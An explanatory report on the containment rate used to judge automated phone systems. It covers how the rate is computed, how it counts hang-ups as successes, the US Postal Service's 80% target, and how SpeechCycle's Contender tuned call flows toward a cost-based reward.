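# Call containment in automated phone systems: how the rate is measured, what optimizing it does, and how it compares with rewarding assistants for keeping users

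## Automated phone systems and the calls they were built to absorb

An interactive voice response (IVR) system is an automated phone system that answers calls, plays prompts, and acts on the keys callers press or the words they speak. Banks, airlines, phone companies and tax offices put these systems in front of their call centers so that human agents take only the calls the system does not finish. Companies usually judge an IVR by its containment rate, the share of incoming calls that never go on to an agent. The rate is easy to collect and closely tied to what a company spends on agents. It does not measure whether callers got what they called for, because of how calls run and how much of them a company can record.

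### One call, step by step

A call arrives over the public telephone network at a switch that queues calls and connects them to free agents. Before an agent answers, the IVR plays a greeting and either a menu ("for billing, press 1") or an open question. On a touch-tone system, each key sends a pair of tones, a scheme that dates from 1963, and a decoder turns the tones back into digits. In a speech system, a recognizer turns the sound into the most likely words, and a language-understanding component matches those words to one of the jobs the system can perform.

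AT&T's How May I Help You, an experimental speech system that answered live customer calls around 2000, could tell apart 14 such jobs, including person-to-person dialing and credit for a misdialed number. Calls in a category called "other" went to a human operator. Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues (2011), in *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*, studied 4,692 of the system's calls, 97% of which ran to five exchanges or fewer.

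Once the system has identified what the caller wants, it collects the details it needs, typically an account or card number, looks them up in the company's database, and reads out the balance or places the order. The caller may then hang up with their business done. The system may instead transfer the call, either because the caller asked for an agent or because the call flow has no options left. The caller then waits in a queue and may give up there. Callers may also hang up partway through the automated process. One AT&T caller wanted credit after reaching the wrong area code. The system asked whether the trouble was a wrong number, a bad connection or a dropped call. The caller, humming impatiently, said it was a wrong number, and hung up when the system asked which number they had dialed.

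Designers map out calls in advance as a call flow, a graph in which each node is an action, such as playing a prompt or listening for certain answers, and each arc is a possible outcome. *Technical Support Dialog Systems* (Acomb, Bloom and colleagues, 2007) describes the dialog module, the building block that commercial designers use. Each module contains everything needed to get one piece of information from a caller, including retries and what to do about silence. The number of modules roughly indicates the size of a system.

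The designer also has to choose between offering a menu and asking an open question. A menu is cheaper to build and more accurate, because the recognizer has only a few answers to tell apart. It works badly when callers have hundreds of different reasons to call, or when the options mean nothing to them. Acomb and colleagues, who built these systems at SpeechCycle, give the example of asking callers whether their problem is with hardware, software or networking. Callers mostly know the symptom, such as no picture or no web, but not the cause. An open question lets them describe the symptom, which a statistical classifier then has to categorize. In one cable-television application, the classifier chose among 79 symptoms and labeled 81% of the relevant utterances correctly. When callers talked about something outside its categories, it detected this only about a quarter of the time.

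### Three generations of speech systems

Acomb and colleagues divide the commercial history up to 2007 into three overlapping generations.

| | Informational | Transactional | Problem-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1994–2001 | 2000–2005 | 2004 to time of writing |
| Typical uses | package tracking, flight status | banking, stock trading, train reservations | customer care, technical support, help desks |
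| Dialog modules | about 10 | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Turns per call | a few | about 10 | 10 to 100 |
| Prompting | menus only | menus, some open questions | menus, open questions, some room for the caller to change course |

The informational systems were mostly touch-tone platforms with speech recognition added, each running its vendor's proprietary software. VoiceXML, a markup language that does for phone dialogs roughly what HTML does for web pages, arrived in 2000 and gave the transactional systems a common standard. Both kinds of system essentially fill in a form with details such as the flight, the account or the amount.

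Troubleshooting is a different sort of task, and the tenfold increase in modules reflects that. Much of the knowledge was in individual agents' heads, and some callers could not tell their modem from their router. A reboot can't be rushed, and a television that the caller has just turned on as instructed can trigger the speech recognizer. Acomb and colleagues also note that people calling about a broken service want a human expert and doubt that a machine can help. But the system could sometimes test the customer's equipment over the network during the call.

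Hand-written call flows have lasted well beyond that period. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026), a paper on voice systems for debt collection, still describes them as the standard industry approach. It lists the familiar complaints that callers do things the designers did not foresee and that every new client needs another flow written and tested. It proposes keeping the flow as explicit data and letting a trained model handle the conversation. Newer voice AI still has trouble with phone calls. On *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a deliberately hard test using simulated customer calls, current systems completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of the tasks, and nine of the configurations finished fewer than 5% of calls with a television in the background.

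### What the system can record

An IVR can log its own behavior in great detail. *System and method for assessing a call center*, a patent by Peterson, Suhm and colleagues from the research company BBN, describes a log that stores each prompt and key press in order, with the timing, the point where the caller left the system, and whether the caller hung up or went on to an agent. Current products work the same way. According to its documentation, the call-center platform NICE CXone logs time stamps, routing decisions, and system and caller responses.

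The log doesn't record why the person called or whether the problem was solved. If the call reaches an agent, someone can listen to the conversation afterwards, and Peterson and colleagues treat that conversation as the "ground truth" about the call. A call that ends inside the system leaves only the last key press and a disconnection. According to Peterson and colleagues, the standard reports of the time nonetheless counted any call that ended in the IVR as "resolved", whether or not the caller had obtained anything useful.

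A call from the AT&T trial shows how wrong that can go. The caller wanted to know how much their bill was. The system took this as a request to bill a call to another number, asked for the numbers it needed, received them, thanked the caller and put the call through. Nothing in that sequence looks like a failure. Walker and colleagues could classify it as one only because people had transcribed the calls and labeled what each caller was asking for. From the log alone, they could have identified only hang-ups and takeovers by human operators.

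Asking callers to confirm a diagnosis is a less reliable check than it may seem, because they sometimes accept a wrong one. Acomb and colleagues checked 895 calls to an internet-support line, where the system named a symptom and the caller answered yes or no. The system identified the right symptom in 62.3% of calls, but callers accepted its guess in 73%. In 13.2% of calls, the caller said yes to a wrong diagnosis. Most of these were near misses, such as a general internet problem in place of a slow connection, so the figure overstates the harm.

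Large organizations have not closed the gap since. The US tax agency, the IRS, logs callers who hang up before choosing an option separately from those who hang up while waiting for an agent. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, the agency's internal watchdog, asked it to find out why calls already connected to an agent get cut off. The IRS replied that without new technology or extensive manual review of recordings, it could not reliably tell whether the taxpayer, the agent or a technical fault had ended a call. The exchange appears in the Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. The Service also asked there for a measure of whether the agency's automated phone and chat systems resolved the taxpayer's issue, and the IRS pointed to its satisfaction surveys in response.

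### Why companies automated

Peterson and colleagues estimated that agents cost a call center at least four times as much as everything else combined, including phone lines and IVR hardware. Berman (2005), in *To Vent Customer Service Frustrations, Press '1'*, a report for ABC News, put the cost per minute at up to a dollar for an agent in the United States, about 40 cents for a call outsourced to India, and less than 15 cents for a computer. The same year, the analyst firm Opus Research put the cost per call at less than a dollar in the IVR and more than four dollars with an agent.

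Good current figures for phone calls alone are hard to find. *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024), from the research firm Gartner, put the median cost of a contact at $1.84 for self-service and $13.50 for channels staffed by people, such as phone, chat and email. But Gartner uses "self-service" broadly. Gartner (2019) gave company websites and mobile apps as examples, at about 10 cents a contact against $8.01 for live channels, so the 2024 self-service figure probably doesn't represent the cost of an IVR call alone. In the same 2019 release, Gartner noted that customers who fail at self-service then phone an agent, and the company pays for both contacts.

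The gap may also narrow. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost. Its figure is per resolution and the older ones are per contact, so they are not directly comparable. But when companies built most of their phone systems, automation was several times cheaper by every estimate above.

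The consultancy McKinsey describes a North American financial institution whose IVR fulfills more than ten million requests a year, around half of all its calls, and saves about $100 million compared with using agents. That is a little under $10 a call, in line with the cost gap Gartner reports.

Automated systems can benefit callers too. A caller can get a bank balance at three in the morning without waiting in a queue. Acomb and colleagues describe fast-growing broadband and cable companies that could not afford enough trained agents, so callers waited a long time and then got poor service from untrained ones. If the system handles routine requests, agents have time for other calls, such as reports of a gas leak, McKinsey's example for utilities.

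Canada's tax agency received 32.2 million calls in the 2024–25 fiscal year, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Agents answered 32% of them, automated services took 44%, and callers abandoned the remaining 24%. Callers who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average. If the automated calls had also gone to agents, the same staff would have faced more than twice as many calls as they answered. The 44% doesn't show how many people preferred self-service, because 8.6 million calls went to the automated services with no option of an agent. The Auditor General also notes that self-service cannot always give the guidance that a complicated case needs. But when the auditors phoned in with general questions about individual taxes, the agents' answers were accurate only 17% of the time.

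### Why a manager wants one number

A company that runs an automated phone system has to judge whether it is worth its price and whether recent changes improved it. Call-center managers traditionally watched measures that Opus Research describes as "rudimentary". The two most important were agent work time, which they tried to keep low, and the capture or automation rate, which they tried to keep high.

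Opus Research's round figures show the appeal of a rate like that. Suppose every call starts in the IVR at a cost of $1, and each transfer to an agent adds $4. If 30% of calls stay in the system, the average call costs $3.80. At 50%, it costs $3.00. Each percentage point therefore saves four cents a call, or $400,000 a year for a company that takes ten million calls. McKinsey's *Transforming interactive voice response systems in utilities* tells executives that raising containment by 5 to 20 percent, together with better caller authentication, can cut total call-center costs by 10 to 30 percent within three to six months. McKinsey advises companies on such projects, so its range may well be skewed toward successful ones.

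More careful measures were available. Peterson and Suhm (2005), in *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit of an automated response*, measured the agent time a system saves by estimating how long an agent would have needed for the same task. The fuller BBN method gives a system some credit even for a transferred call, if it has already identified the caller or picked the right department. But a full BBN assessment required recording thousands of calls from beginning to end and having people annotate the conversations with agents.

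The engineers also wanted a single figure, because nobody can judge a call flow of a thousand modules by reading through it. Acomb and colleagues point out that a company with a "global measure of performance" can compare competing prompts on live callers. Every call log records whether the caller was transferred, so the company can compute such a measure at almost no cost, without anyone listening to calls.

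## How the containment rate is computed and what it counts as success

A company computes a containment rate from the number of calls in its log that entered the automated system and the number that the system passed on to an agent.

containment rate = 1 − (transfers ÷ calls entering the system)

If 100 calls come in and 30 go to an agent, the rate is 70%. The formula leaves open what happened in the other 70 calls. Some of those callers got what they wanted from the system (call their number R). Some abandoned the call, meaning that they hung up before they had what they called for (A). And sometimes the system or the phone line cut off a caller who was still trying, for instance after a few failed attempts to understand an answer (D). With T for transfers, the same rate is

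containment rate = (R + A + D) ÷ (R + A + D + T)

R, A and D enter the formula in the same way. If a company changes its call flow and one in every hundred callers no longer reaches an agent, the rate rises by one percentage point whether that caller now gets an answer, gives up or gets cut off.

The company can't simply pull R out and report it separately, because satisfied and frustrated callers usually leave the same disconnection in the log.

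### Which calls go into the count

Even the two basic counts depend on choices. Of 100 calls, for example, the system might resolve 40 and transfer 30 to agents, while callers hang up on the other 30. Ten of the hang-ups might come in the first few seconds, and 10 of the transfers might be planned, meaning that the designers decided in advance to send all calls of that kind, such as fraud reports, to an agent.

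| What the company counts | Calculation | Containment rate |
|---|---|---|
| All calls, all transfers | 1 − 30/100 | 70% |
| Short calls left out | 1 − 30/90 | 67% |
| Planned transfers left out altogether | 1 − 20/90 | 78% |
| Short calls and planned transfers left out | 1 − 20/80 | 75% |
| Planned transfers kept as calls but not as transfers | 1 − 20/100 | 80% |

There is a reasonable case for leaving out short calls, since someone who dialed the wrong number tells the company nothing about its phone system. Leaving them out lowers the rate, because they would otherwise all count as contained. But it also drops people who hung up as soon as they heard a machine, and a company might want to know about those. Leaving out planned transfers raises the rate, which is also defensible, because a system that sends a fraud victim straight to the fraud desk has worked as intended. The last row is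 harder to defend, since it counts ten calls as contained even though agents took them.

The company also has to decide when a transfer has happened. In 2018 the US Postal Service's Office of Inspector General (USPS OIG), the agency's watchdog, published figures that show how much this can matter. According to USPS OIG's *Improving the Customer Experience with USPS Customer Care Centers* (2018), the Postal Service's customer lines received 60.7 million calls in the 2017 fiscal year. Agents answered 11.5 million of them, and another 7.6 million callers hung up while waiting for an agent. If a call counts as transferred once it enters the agents' queue, containment that year was about 69%. If it counts only once an agent picks up, containment was about 81%, and 7.6 million people who gave up on hold appear as successes of the automated system. (Both percentages are approximate, because some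 calls to agents appear twice in the data.)

Finally, a company can calculate the rate by call or by problem. If someone phones three times about one missing parcel, hangs up on the menu twice and reaches an agent on the third try, two of the three calls were contained, so the rate by call is 67%. The rate by problem is zero, because the caller's only problem went to an agent.

### Automation, completion and deflection rates

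Companies use several other names for such rates, often inconsistently. Strictly, an automation rate is the share of calls in which the system itself met the caller's need. In the example above, this is R divided by all calls, or 40%, while containment is 70%. In practice, people often use the two terms for the same number. Higgins, Widdows and colleagues (2021), in *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, mention "automation rate or containment rate" as one of the most common measures in the industry. They know the industry's usage from working at LivePerson, which sells customer-service chat systems. A reader who sees an "automation rate" in a vendor's brochure should therefore check whether anyone established that the callers got what they wanted.

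Higgins and colleagues also explain why there is so little academic work on containment. Most research systems have no human agents to transfer callers to, so there is no containment rate to measure.

Deflection rate usually means the share of would-be agent contacts that a company steers to a cheaper channel, such as its website or a chatbot. To compute it, the company has to estimate how many people would otherwise have reached an agent, which no log records. Someone who accepts a link by text message and hangs up normally counts as deflected, even if the link doesn't help.

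Completion rate, the number of completed calls divided by all calls, avoids one flaw of containment because it doesn't count a call abandoned halfway as a success. But Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues (2009), who built commercial phone systems at SpeechCycle, put it first on their list of measures with major disadvantages in *A Handsome Set of Metrics to Measure Utterance Classification Performance*. They object that too many things affect the rate at once. Some are outside the system's control, such as callers hanging up, asking for a human, or calling about something the system was never meant to handle. Others are within it, such as speech recognition, dialog design, technical stability and the connection to the company's databases. In their experience, a small change of wording in the introductory prompt could improve the completion rate significantly, while a major improvement to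 the speech recognition right after that prompt might do nothing for it.

This objection matters mainly to engineers. Someone who has just improved a speech recognizer wants to know whether it got better, and a rate that also depends on the billing database is a poor way to find out. The objection has less force when judging whether callers get served, because a caller who fails doesn't much care which component was responsible. The observation about the introductory prompt is more troubling because it isn't specific to completion. If a few words at the start of a call can change how many people stay in the system, they can also change the containment rate without the system getting any better at its work.

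Adding a hang-up rate doesn't show whether calls succeeded either. Suendermann and colleagues point out that some callers hang up because they can't get their problem solved, and others because it has been solved and they don't need the closing prompts. Some people also dislike talking to machines and will hang up even on a good one. Average call length is just as ambiguous, since calls can run long because the system asks redundant questions or because it works well enough that callers are willing to keep going. "Completed" also needs a definition. If it means that the call reached the last prompt, it includes calls in which the caller was given the status of the wrong parcel.

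### A worked example with repeat calls

Many callers who hang up still have their problem, and some call again. The system logs each new attempt as a separate call, so it is easy to underestimate the gap between containment and resolution.

Suppose that on any call the system resolves the problem with probability 40%, transfers the caller with probability 30%, and loses the caller to a hang-up with probability 30%. Half of those who hang up call again and face the same odds. The other half give up for good. Write s, t and h for the three probabilities and r for the chance of calling again. A problem leads to another call with probability rh, so the average number of calls per problem is

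1 + rh + (rh)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − rh)

With r = 0.5 and h = 0.3, that is 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18. Multiplying it by s gives the share of problems the system eventually solves, multiplying it by t gives the share agents take, and multiplying it by (1 − r)h gives the share callers give up on. Containment is 70%, and out of 100 problems, the system solves 47, agents take 35, and callers give up on 18.

Suppose the company now hides the option of speaking to an agent, so that only 10% of calls end in a transfer and 50% end in a hang-up. The system still resolves 40% of calls, but containment rises to 90%. Out of every 100 problems, agents take 13 and callers give up on 33.

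The company could also have reached 90% containment by improving the system until it resolved 60% of calls, while hang-ups stayed at 30%. The last column shows this case.

| | Original design | Agent option hidden | System improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the system, per call | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Transferred, per call | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Hung up, per call | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| **Containment rate** | **70%** | **90%** | **90%** |
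| Calls made per 100 problems | 118 | 133 | 118 |
| Problems solved by the system | 47 | 53 | 71 |
| Problems taken by agents | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Problems given up | 18 | 33 | 18 |

(Some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.) A manager who looks only at the containment rate can't tell the second design from the third, even though callers give up on almost twice as many problems under the second.

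Hiding the agent option also lowers costs, as improving the system would, so a drop in costs doesn't show which one happened. At $1 for each call into the system and $4 more for each transfer, the round figures used earlier, the original design costs about $259 per 100 problems. Hiding the agent option lowers that to $187. Improving the system would lower it to $165, not counting the cost of the improvement work.

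The example assumes that every caller has the same odds on every call, whatever their problem and however often they have called before. It also assumes that half of those who hang up try again in all three designs, that nobody goes to a website or a branch office, and that the system never cuts anyone off. If "taken by agents" is to mean "solved", agents must also solve every call that reaches them.

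The assumption of equal odds matters most, and it makes the hidden-agent design look better than it is. In the table, the system solves 53 problems after the company hides the agent option, up from 47, though the system hasn't improved. The extra six come from people who couldn't find an agent, called back, and got another 40% chance. Real callers often want an agent because the system can't do what they need, and then calling back won't help.

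Suppose instead that the system can always solve 40 of the 100 problems and can never solve the other 60, that first-call outcomes stay the same, and that half of those who hang up try again. In the original design, agents take 40 problems and callers give up on 20. With the agent option hidden, agents take 17 and callers give up on 43. Hiding the option raises containment from 67% to 88%, much as before, but more than doubles the number of problems callers give up on.

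The error can also go in the other direction. Some people ask for an agent out of habit when the system could have helped them. If the company makes agents harder to reach, some of these callers will use the system and get what they came for, and s will go up. The size of this group will differ from one phone line to the next, and it can't be worked out from the containment rate.

### The US Postal Service's 80% target

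The Postal Service put its first IVR on its customer line in 1996. It overhauled the system in 2015, when call volume was rising and satisfaction was falling. It wanted to contain more calls, both to save money and to shorten the wait for callers who needed an agent. The second motive was a good one. In fiscal year 2017, the average wait for an agent was over 13 minutes, and nearly 40% of the callers who joined the queue hung up.

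USPS OIG's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) examines the Postal Service's phone line, which took more than 90 million calls in fiscal year 2020, compared with roughly 100 million for the whole IRS. The Postal Service aimed to contain 80% of calls. It contained 62% in fiscal year 2018 and 78% in the first eight months of fiscal year 2021 (October 2020 to May 2021).

Part of the rise looks like real improvement. In the 2019 fiscal year the agency worked on package-tracking calls, many of which were then going to agents. It later let callers pick menu options on a smartphone screen during the call and file their own service requests. The share of tracking calls that stayed in the system rose from 48% to 72% over the period. But containment jumped by 10 percentage points between March and May 2020, when the pandemic delayed packages and many more people called to ask where theirs were. A jump that quick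 was probably due partly to what people were calling about.

#### Hang-ups in the contained calls

The paper lists three measures that call centers commonly track: the containment rate, the transfer rate, and the abandonment rate, which is the share of callers who hang up before completing the call flow. The first two always add up to 100%, so tracking the transfer rate as well as the containment rate adds no information. In the 2018 fiscal year they were 62% and 38%. The abandonment rate would have added information, but the Postal Service did not measure it for its IVR. It tracked abandonment only for callers who had already reached the agents' queue.

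Anyone who hung up inside the automated system therefore counted as successfully contained. *Dialing Up Customer Service at USPS*, a USPS OIG blog post about the findings, gives the example of a person who hangs up in frustration before getting the information they wanted. The Postal Service would still count that call as resolved.

The agency distinguished two kinds of contained call in its log, though it made no formal use of the distinction. If callers stayed on the line for the recorded thank-you message at the end, the agency logged a "graceful disconnect". If they hung up before the message, it logged a "customer-ended call". Most contained calls were customer-ended. Since 78% of all calls were contained, fewer than 39% of all calls verifiably ran to the end of the call flow without a transfer. The agency's data can't establish how many callers got what they wanted. The share could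 be well above that of the verified calls, since many people hang up as soon as they hear when their parcel will arrive, or below it, since staying for the thank-you message doesn't prove that the call was useful.

USPS OIG's conclusion that the Postal Service was overstating its containment rate isn't quite right if taken literally. The paper defines containment as the share of calls not transferred to an agent, and by that definition 78% was correct. The Postal Service instead overstated the share of callers it had served, by treating containment as a measure of that.

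#### Rates by type of call

The Postal Service sorted its calls into 26 types. The rates below cover October 2020 to May 2021.

| Type of call | Contained |
|---|---|
| General inquiry | 93% |
| Passports | 91% |
| Post office lookup | 90% |
| Package tracking | 72% |
| International tracking | 63% |
| Redelivery | 62% |
| Hold mail request | 60% |
| Change of address | 56% |
| Calls needing specialized expertise | often under 5% |

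USPS OIG considers this pattern sensible. The system did best when it only had to relay information, less well when callers had to supply details such as a tracking number, and worst when the matter needed a specialist. That explanation fits calls to look up a post office, but it doesn't fit the top row, general inquiries, very well. The system labeled every incoming call a general inquiry and changed the label only if the caller's later menu choices pointed to another type. A person who listened to the opening menu and hung up would, it seems, have stayed a general inquiry and counted as contained.

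General inquiries made up nearly half of all calls and had a 93% containment rate, so they accounted for more than half of contained calls. The containment rate for all other calls works out to around 65%.

The 91% containment rate for passport calls is also odd because, according to a footnote in the paper, the only passport question the IVR could help with was where to find a post office that accepts applications. Perhaps nearly all of these callers wanted to know that, but it seems at least as likely that many had another question and hung up when the system couldn't answer it.

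The transfers in the bottom row lowered the overall rate, even though the watchdog describes them as a good thing because the system was sending people to a part of the agency that was more likely to help them, such as the Postal Inspection Service. Every correct referral would therefore have set back a manager trying to raise the rate from 78% to 80%, while every hang-up would have helped.

#### What the Postal Service saved

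The savings estimate covers package tracking alone. An agent cost $47.59 an hour in pay and benefits, or about 79 cents a minute. Tracking calls took agents an average of 7 minutes and 27 seconds, so each one cost $5.91. In the 2020 fiscal year the IVR contained nearly 12 million tracking calls, which USPS OIG estimates saved close to $69 million. The roughly 10 million tracking calls that went to agents cost nearly $58 million.

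The watchdog cautions that the calls that reached agents were the harder ones, so if agents had also taken the easy ones, the average call might have been shorter and the saving smaller. The estimate may also be too high because it counts a full saving for every contained call, including those in which the caller gave up. It also assumes that each of those callers would otherwise have spoken to an agent, although a few years earlier four in ten of the people in the queue had hung up before anyone answered.

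A caller who gives up saves the agency money if they don't call back. But the paper objects to counting such calls as successes, so it is strange that it values them at $5.91 each. The same passage says that "it is essential that the Postal Service maximize its containment rate".

#### What callers said

Satisfaction rose along with containment, which counts against the simplest story, in which the Postal Service just made its agents harder to reach. In the survey that followed IVR calls, 44% of respondents were very or mostly satisfied in the 2019 fiscal year and 57% in 2020. More of them found the system easy to use, and fewer had called several times about the same thing. (A change of scale rules out a comparison with 2018, so this is a single year's improvement inside a longer rise in containment.)

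The 2020 results were still not good. In the survey, 26% of respondents were very dissatisfied, 20% found the system very complex, and nearly four in ten had not resolved their issue in it. If callers with tracking questions were like the rest, more than a third of the $69 million came from calls that left the problem unsolved.

About 694,000 people completed that survey, on a line that took over 90 million calls. The system offered it only to callers who had finished a call flow. It isn't certain which way this biases the results. Leaving out people who hung up in the middle of a menu would probably make the results look better than they should, but the survey also missed everyone who got their answer and hung up satisfied.

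Callers who reached an agent did not always get their problem solved either. In the 2017 surveys, 56% of respondents who used only the IVR had accomplished their task, compared with 43% of those who spoke to an agent. Agents probably got the harder questions, as USPS OIG suggests. If agents in the worked example had also failed this often, the number of unsolved problems would be higher in every column.

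The Postal Service's performance goals used a score that combined the IVR survey with the survey about live agents. The agency had a target for containment but none for satisfaction with the IVR alone. Through 2020, the IVR survey made up 75% of the combined score, which was 60.03 out of 100 that year. The agency made 60.03 its target for 2021 but also dropped the weighting, which gave more influence to the agent survey, where scores were higher. The 2020 answers would have scored 61.90 under the new method, so the agency could have met its 2021 target without any improvement in caller satisfaction.

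#### What the Postal Service did afterwards

The paper's only recommendation is that the Postal Service measure the rate of complete, contained calls and the rate of incomplete, abandoned calls. Management agreed and said it would work with the IVR supplier to introduce new reporting in five phases, starting in early 2022 and finishing by December 31, 2022.

It isn't clear that this ever happened. In March 2026, more than three years after the deadline, the web page for USPS OIG's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) still marked the recommendation as open. USPS OIG's *Open Audit Recommendations*, a running list, also marked it as open that January. The recommendation is missing from the list of unimplemented ones in USPS OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which runs to the end of March, but so are two other white-paper recommendations that the website shows as open. It is more likely that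 the report to Congress leaves out older white papers than that the Postal Service acted on the recommendation.

Meanwhile, the agency was replacing its phone system. Nextgov's *USPS plans to use AI to enhance customer service* (2025) reported that Marc McCrery, the agency's vice president for customer experience, had announced a move to a cloud platform where callers could speak naturally, which he called "the start of our AI journey". The switch came in May 2025 and went badly at first. According to USPS's *FY 2025 Annual Report to Congress*, satisfaction with the IVR fell because the new system had trouble recognizing what callers said. The combined call-center score fell from 85.62% before the move to 84.80% at the end of the year, just under the 85% target. The scoring method has changed since 2020, so these scores can't be compared with the 60.03. The report's customer experience section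 gives satisfaction scores for seven parts of the business but no containment or abandonment rate, so outside readers can't tell whether containment rose or fell while the system had trouble recognizing speech.

Callers still queue for Postal Service agents. FedTech's *Federal Agencies Turn to AI to Transform Contact Centers at Scale* (2026) puts the volume at about 60,000 customer-service calls a day, of which staff could answer roughly 45,000 on a good day. The whole line averaged about 250,000 calls a day in 2020, so the 60,000 are probably the calls that get past the automated system. The Postal Service has since given its agents an AI tool that searches its knowledge base, hoping the same number of people can answer more calls.

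## How phone systems were tuned automatically toward fewer agent calls

A company that wants a higher containment rate usually has its designers rewrite part of the call flow and then monitors the results. Around 2010, two companies automated some of this work on live phone systems. SpeechCycle did so on troubleshooting lines for cable companies, and the French phone company Orange on a repair line for landlines. Both systems tried different prompts on different callers and gradually sent more calls to the prompts that scored best. To make this scoring possible, both companies had to assign numerical values to a finished call, a transfer and a hang-up.

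### How SpeechCycle's Contender chose between designs

According to the patent *System and method for optimizing call flows of a spoken dialog system* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2014), designers decide much of a call flow by "gut feeling", including how long to wait for an answer, which question to ask first, and when to send a caller to an agent. The patent covers Contender, SpeechCycle's method for making these decisions based on the results of live calls.

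*One Year of Contender* (Suendermann and Pieraccini, 2012) uses the waiting time as an example. The designers make ten copies of the same step, each with a different time-out, and place a Contender in front of them, which picks one at random for each call. The log records which copy the caller got, whether the call ended up automated, and how long it lasted. An analysis program uses the logs to calculate each copy's average score and estimate the probability that it is the best. The Contender then uses those probabilities to choose among the copies, so a copy with an 80% chance of being the best gets 80% of the calls.

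The simplest possible score is 1 for an automated call and 0 for any other. If a version has had c₁ automated calls and c₀ others, the plausibility of each possible automation rate p is proportional to

p^c₁ × (1 − p)^c₀

To compare two versions, the program considers every pair of rates they might have, weights each pair by its plausibility, and adds up the pairs in which the first version has the higher rate. Suppose two prompts have had 100 calls each, and the system automated 60 calls with the first and 50 with the second. The first prompt is then the better one with a probability of about 92%, and it gets about 92% of the next calls. (In production, SpeechCycle mostly used t-tests, which need much less computing.)

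A conventional trial would split the calls evenly until one version had clearly won, which can take months. Contender starts sending more calls to the likely winner right away. In an early test with 38,004 calls, this raised the average score by about 12% over an even split, although hardly any of the differences were statistically significant yet.

It also makes sense to keep sending a few calls to the options that seem to be doing worse. On a line for questions about internet phone service, an open question ("Briefly tell me what you're calling about today") did so much better than a menu that at one point the program sent it every call. The open question's results then declined, the program began to compare the two again, and after a year the menu was ahead.

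### The reward and the price of a second

SpeechCycle based its score on money. An automated call saves the company some amount W_A, because no agent has to take it. Every second in the automated system costs W_T in hosting, licenses and phone charges. A call therefore saves W_A·A − W_T·T, where A is 1 if the system automated the call and 0 if it didn't, and T is the handling time, meaning the caller's time in the automated system. Dividing by W_T gives the reward in seconds:

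R = T_A·A − T

Averaged over many calls, A is the automation rate, which Suendermann and Pieraccini define as the fraction of calls "that satisfied the call reason", and T is the average handling time. A, T and R had different meanings in the earlier containment formulas, where they stood for abandoned calls, transfers and resolved calls. The trade-off factor T_A = W_A ÷ W_T is the length at which an automated call costs as much as it saves.

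For example, if T_A is 600 seconds, a new prompt that raises the automation rate by two percentage points is worth having as long as it adds less than 0.02 × 600 = 12 seconds to the average call.

SpeechCycle set the factor much higher. In the patent's example, an agent costs $12.50 per call and the system costs 15 cents a minute, which makes T_A 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. A gain of two percentage points in automation then justifies 100 more seconds per call. SpeechCycle used 5,000 seconds in many of its tests and 7,166 in some others, depending on what the client wanted. In two of seven early tests, the factor was effectively infinite, so only automation counted.

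With a factor this high, sending a caller to an agent early rarely increases the reward. At 5,000 seconds, keeping a caller in the system for another minute before a transfer increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of automating the call by more than 1.2 percentage points (60 ÷ 5,000). Callers whose calls still aren't automated lose a minute, which enters the reward only as 15 cents of running costs. Whether they then reach an agent or hang up doesn't affect the reward, since A is zero either way.

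In two kinds of test, rebooting every caller's equipment scored higher than asking or checking something first. When callers to one cable-television line had no picture, the system either rebooted their cable box immediately or first asked whether all their televisions had the problem. If they said yes, it assumed an outage and transferred them. SpeechCycle reported scores divided by T_A, so that 0.01 is worth one percentage point of automation. Rebooting every box scored 0.309, compared with 0.159 for asking first. For callers whose internet phone had no dial tone, rebooting every modem scored 0.267, compared with 0.204 for checking the modem's lights first and transferring the caller if a reboot looked useless.

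Suendermann and colleagues say the modem result confirms a general assumption that a flow which "actively escalates callers" won't do better when automation is part of the reward. Rebooting may well have been the right choice. Perhaps many people who said all their televisions were out had a fault that a reboot could fix, and the question sent them to an agent unnecessarily. But rebooting would also score better if it helped only a few callers and delayed everyone else.

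### What the extra automated calls amounted to

Use of Contender grew quickly. *Large-scale experiments on data-driven design of commercial spoken dialog systems* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2011) reported on 26 Contenders and about 15 million calls. By June 2012, SpeechCycle had released 233 Contenders, which had handled 39 million calls. According to Suendermann and Pieraccini, the ten best alone added about 100,000 automated calls a month.

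That figure may overstate what Contender added. Each Contender's estimate compares its best version with its worst, but designers who chose by instinct would sometimes have picked the best version anyway. Suendermann and Pieraccini call these estimates upper bounds and warn that the total gain from several Contenders in one call flow isn't simply the sum of their individual gains.

Testing different ways of inviting callers to use the automated system produced one of the largest gains, up to about 32,000 automated calls a month. SpeechCycle had already noticed with introductory prompts that wording alone can raise the rate, without any change to the troubleshooting.

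It also wasn't always clear which version was better. A call-center manager wanted one line to ask callers to reboot their cable box by hand before the system tried to do it remotely, because the center's agents worked in that order. After 223 days, the data favored the manager's order with near certainty. After 376 days, in what appears to be the same test, they favored the opposite order with near certainty. The trade-off factor had dropped from 7,166 to 5,000 seconds in the meantime, which gave call length more weight, but the callers' problems may also have changed. Either way, each result applied to that client, with the trade-off factor and callers it had at the time.

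Suendermann and Pieraccini knew that the reward left out how callers felt about the call. They mention methods for estimating this, but say that clients "often insist on using metrics directly tied to the savings". SpeechCycle had an automatic method of its own, described in *System and method for robust evaluation of the user experience* (2010). Dayanidhi, Evanini and colleagues had 15 experts listen to recorded calls and rate from 1 to 5 how well the system treated the caller. They then trained a program on 1,188 of these calls to predict the rating from four facts in the log: how well the system had identified the reason for the call, the number of recognition errors, the number of requests for an agent, and how the call ended. On 202 other calls, the program agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

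SpeechCycle could therefore have added an estimate of caller experience to the reward without anyone listening to millions of calls, but this might not have solved the problem. Requests for an agent probably lower the predicted rating, so a design that discouraged callers from asking for one could raise the rating without improving their experience.

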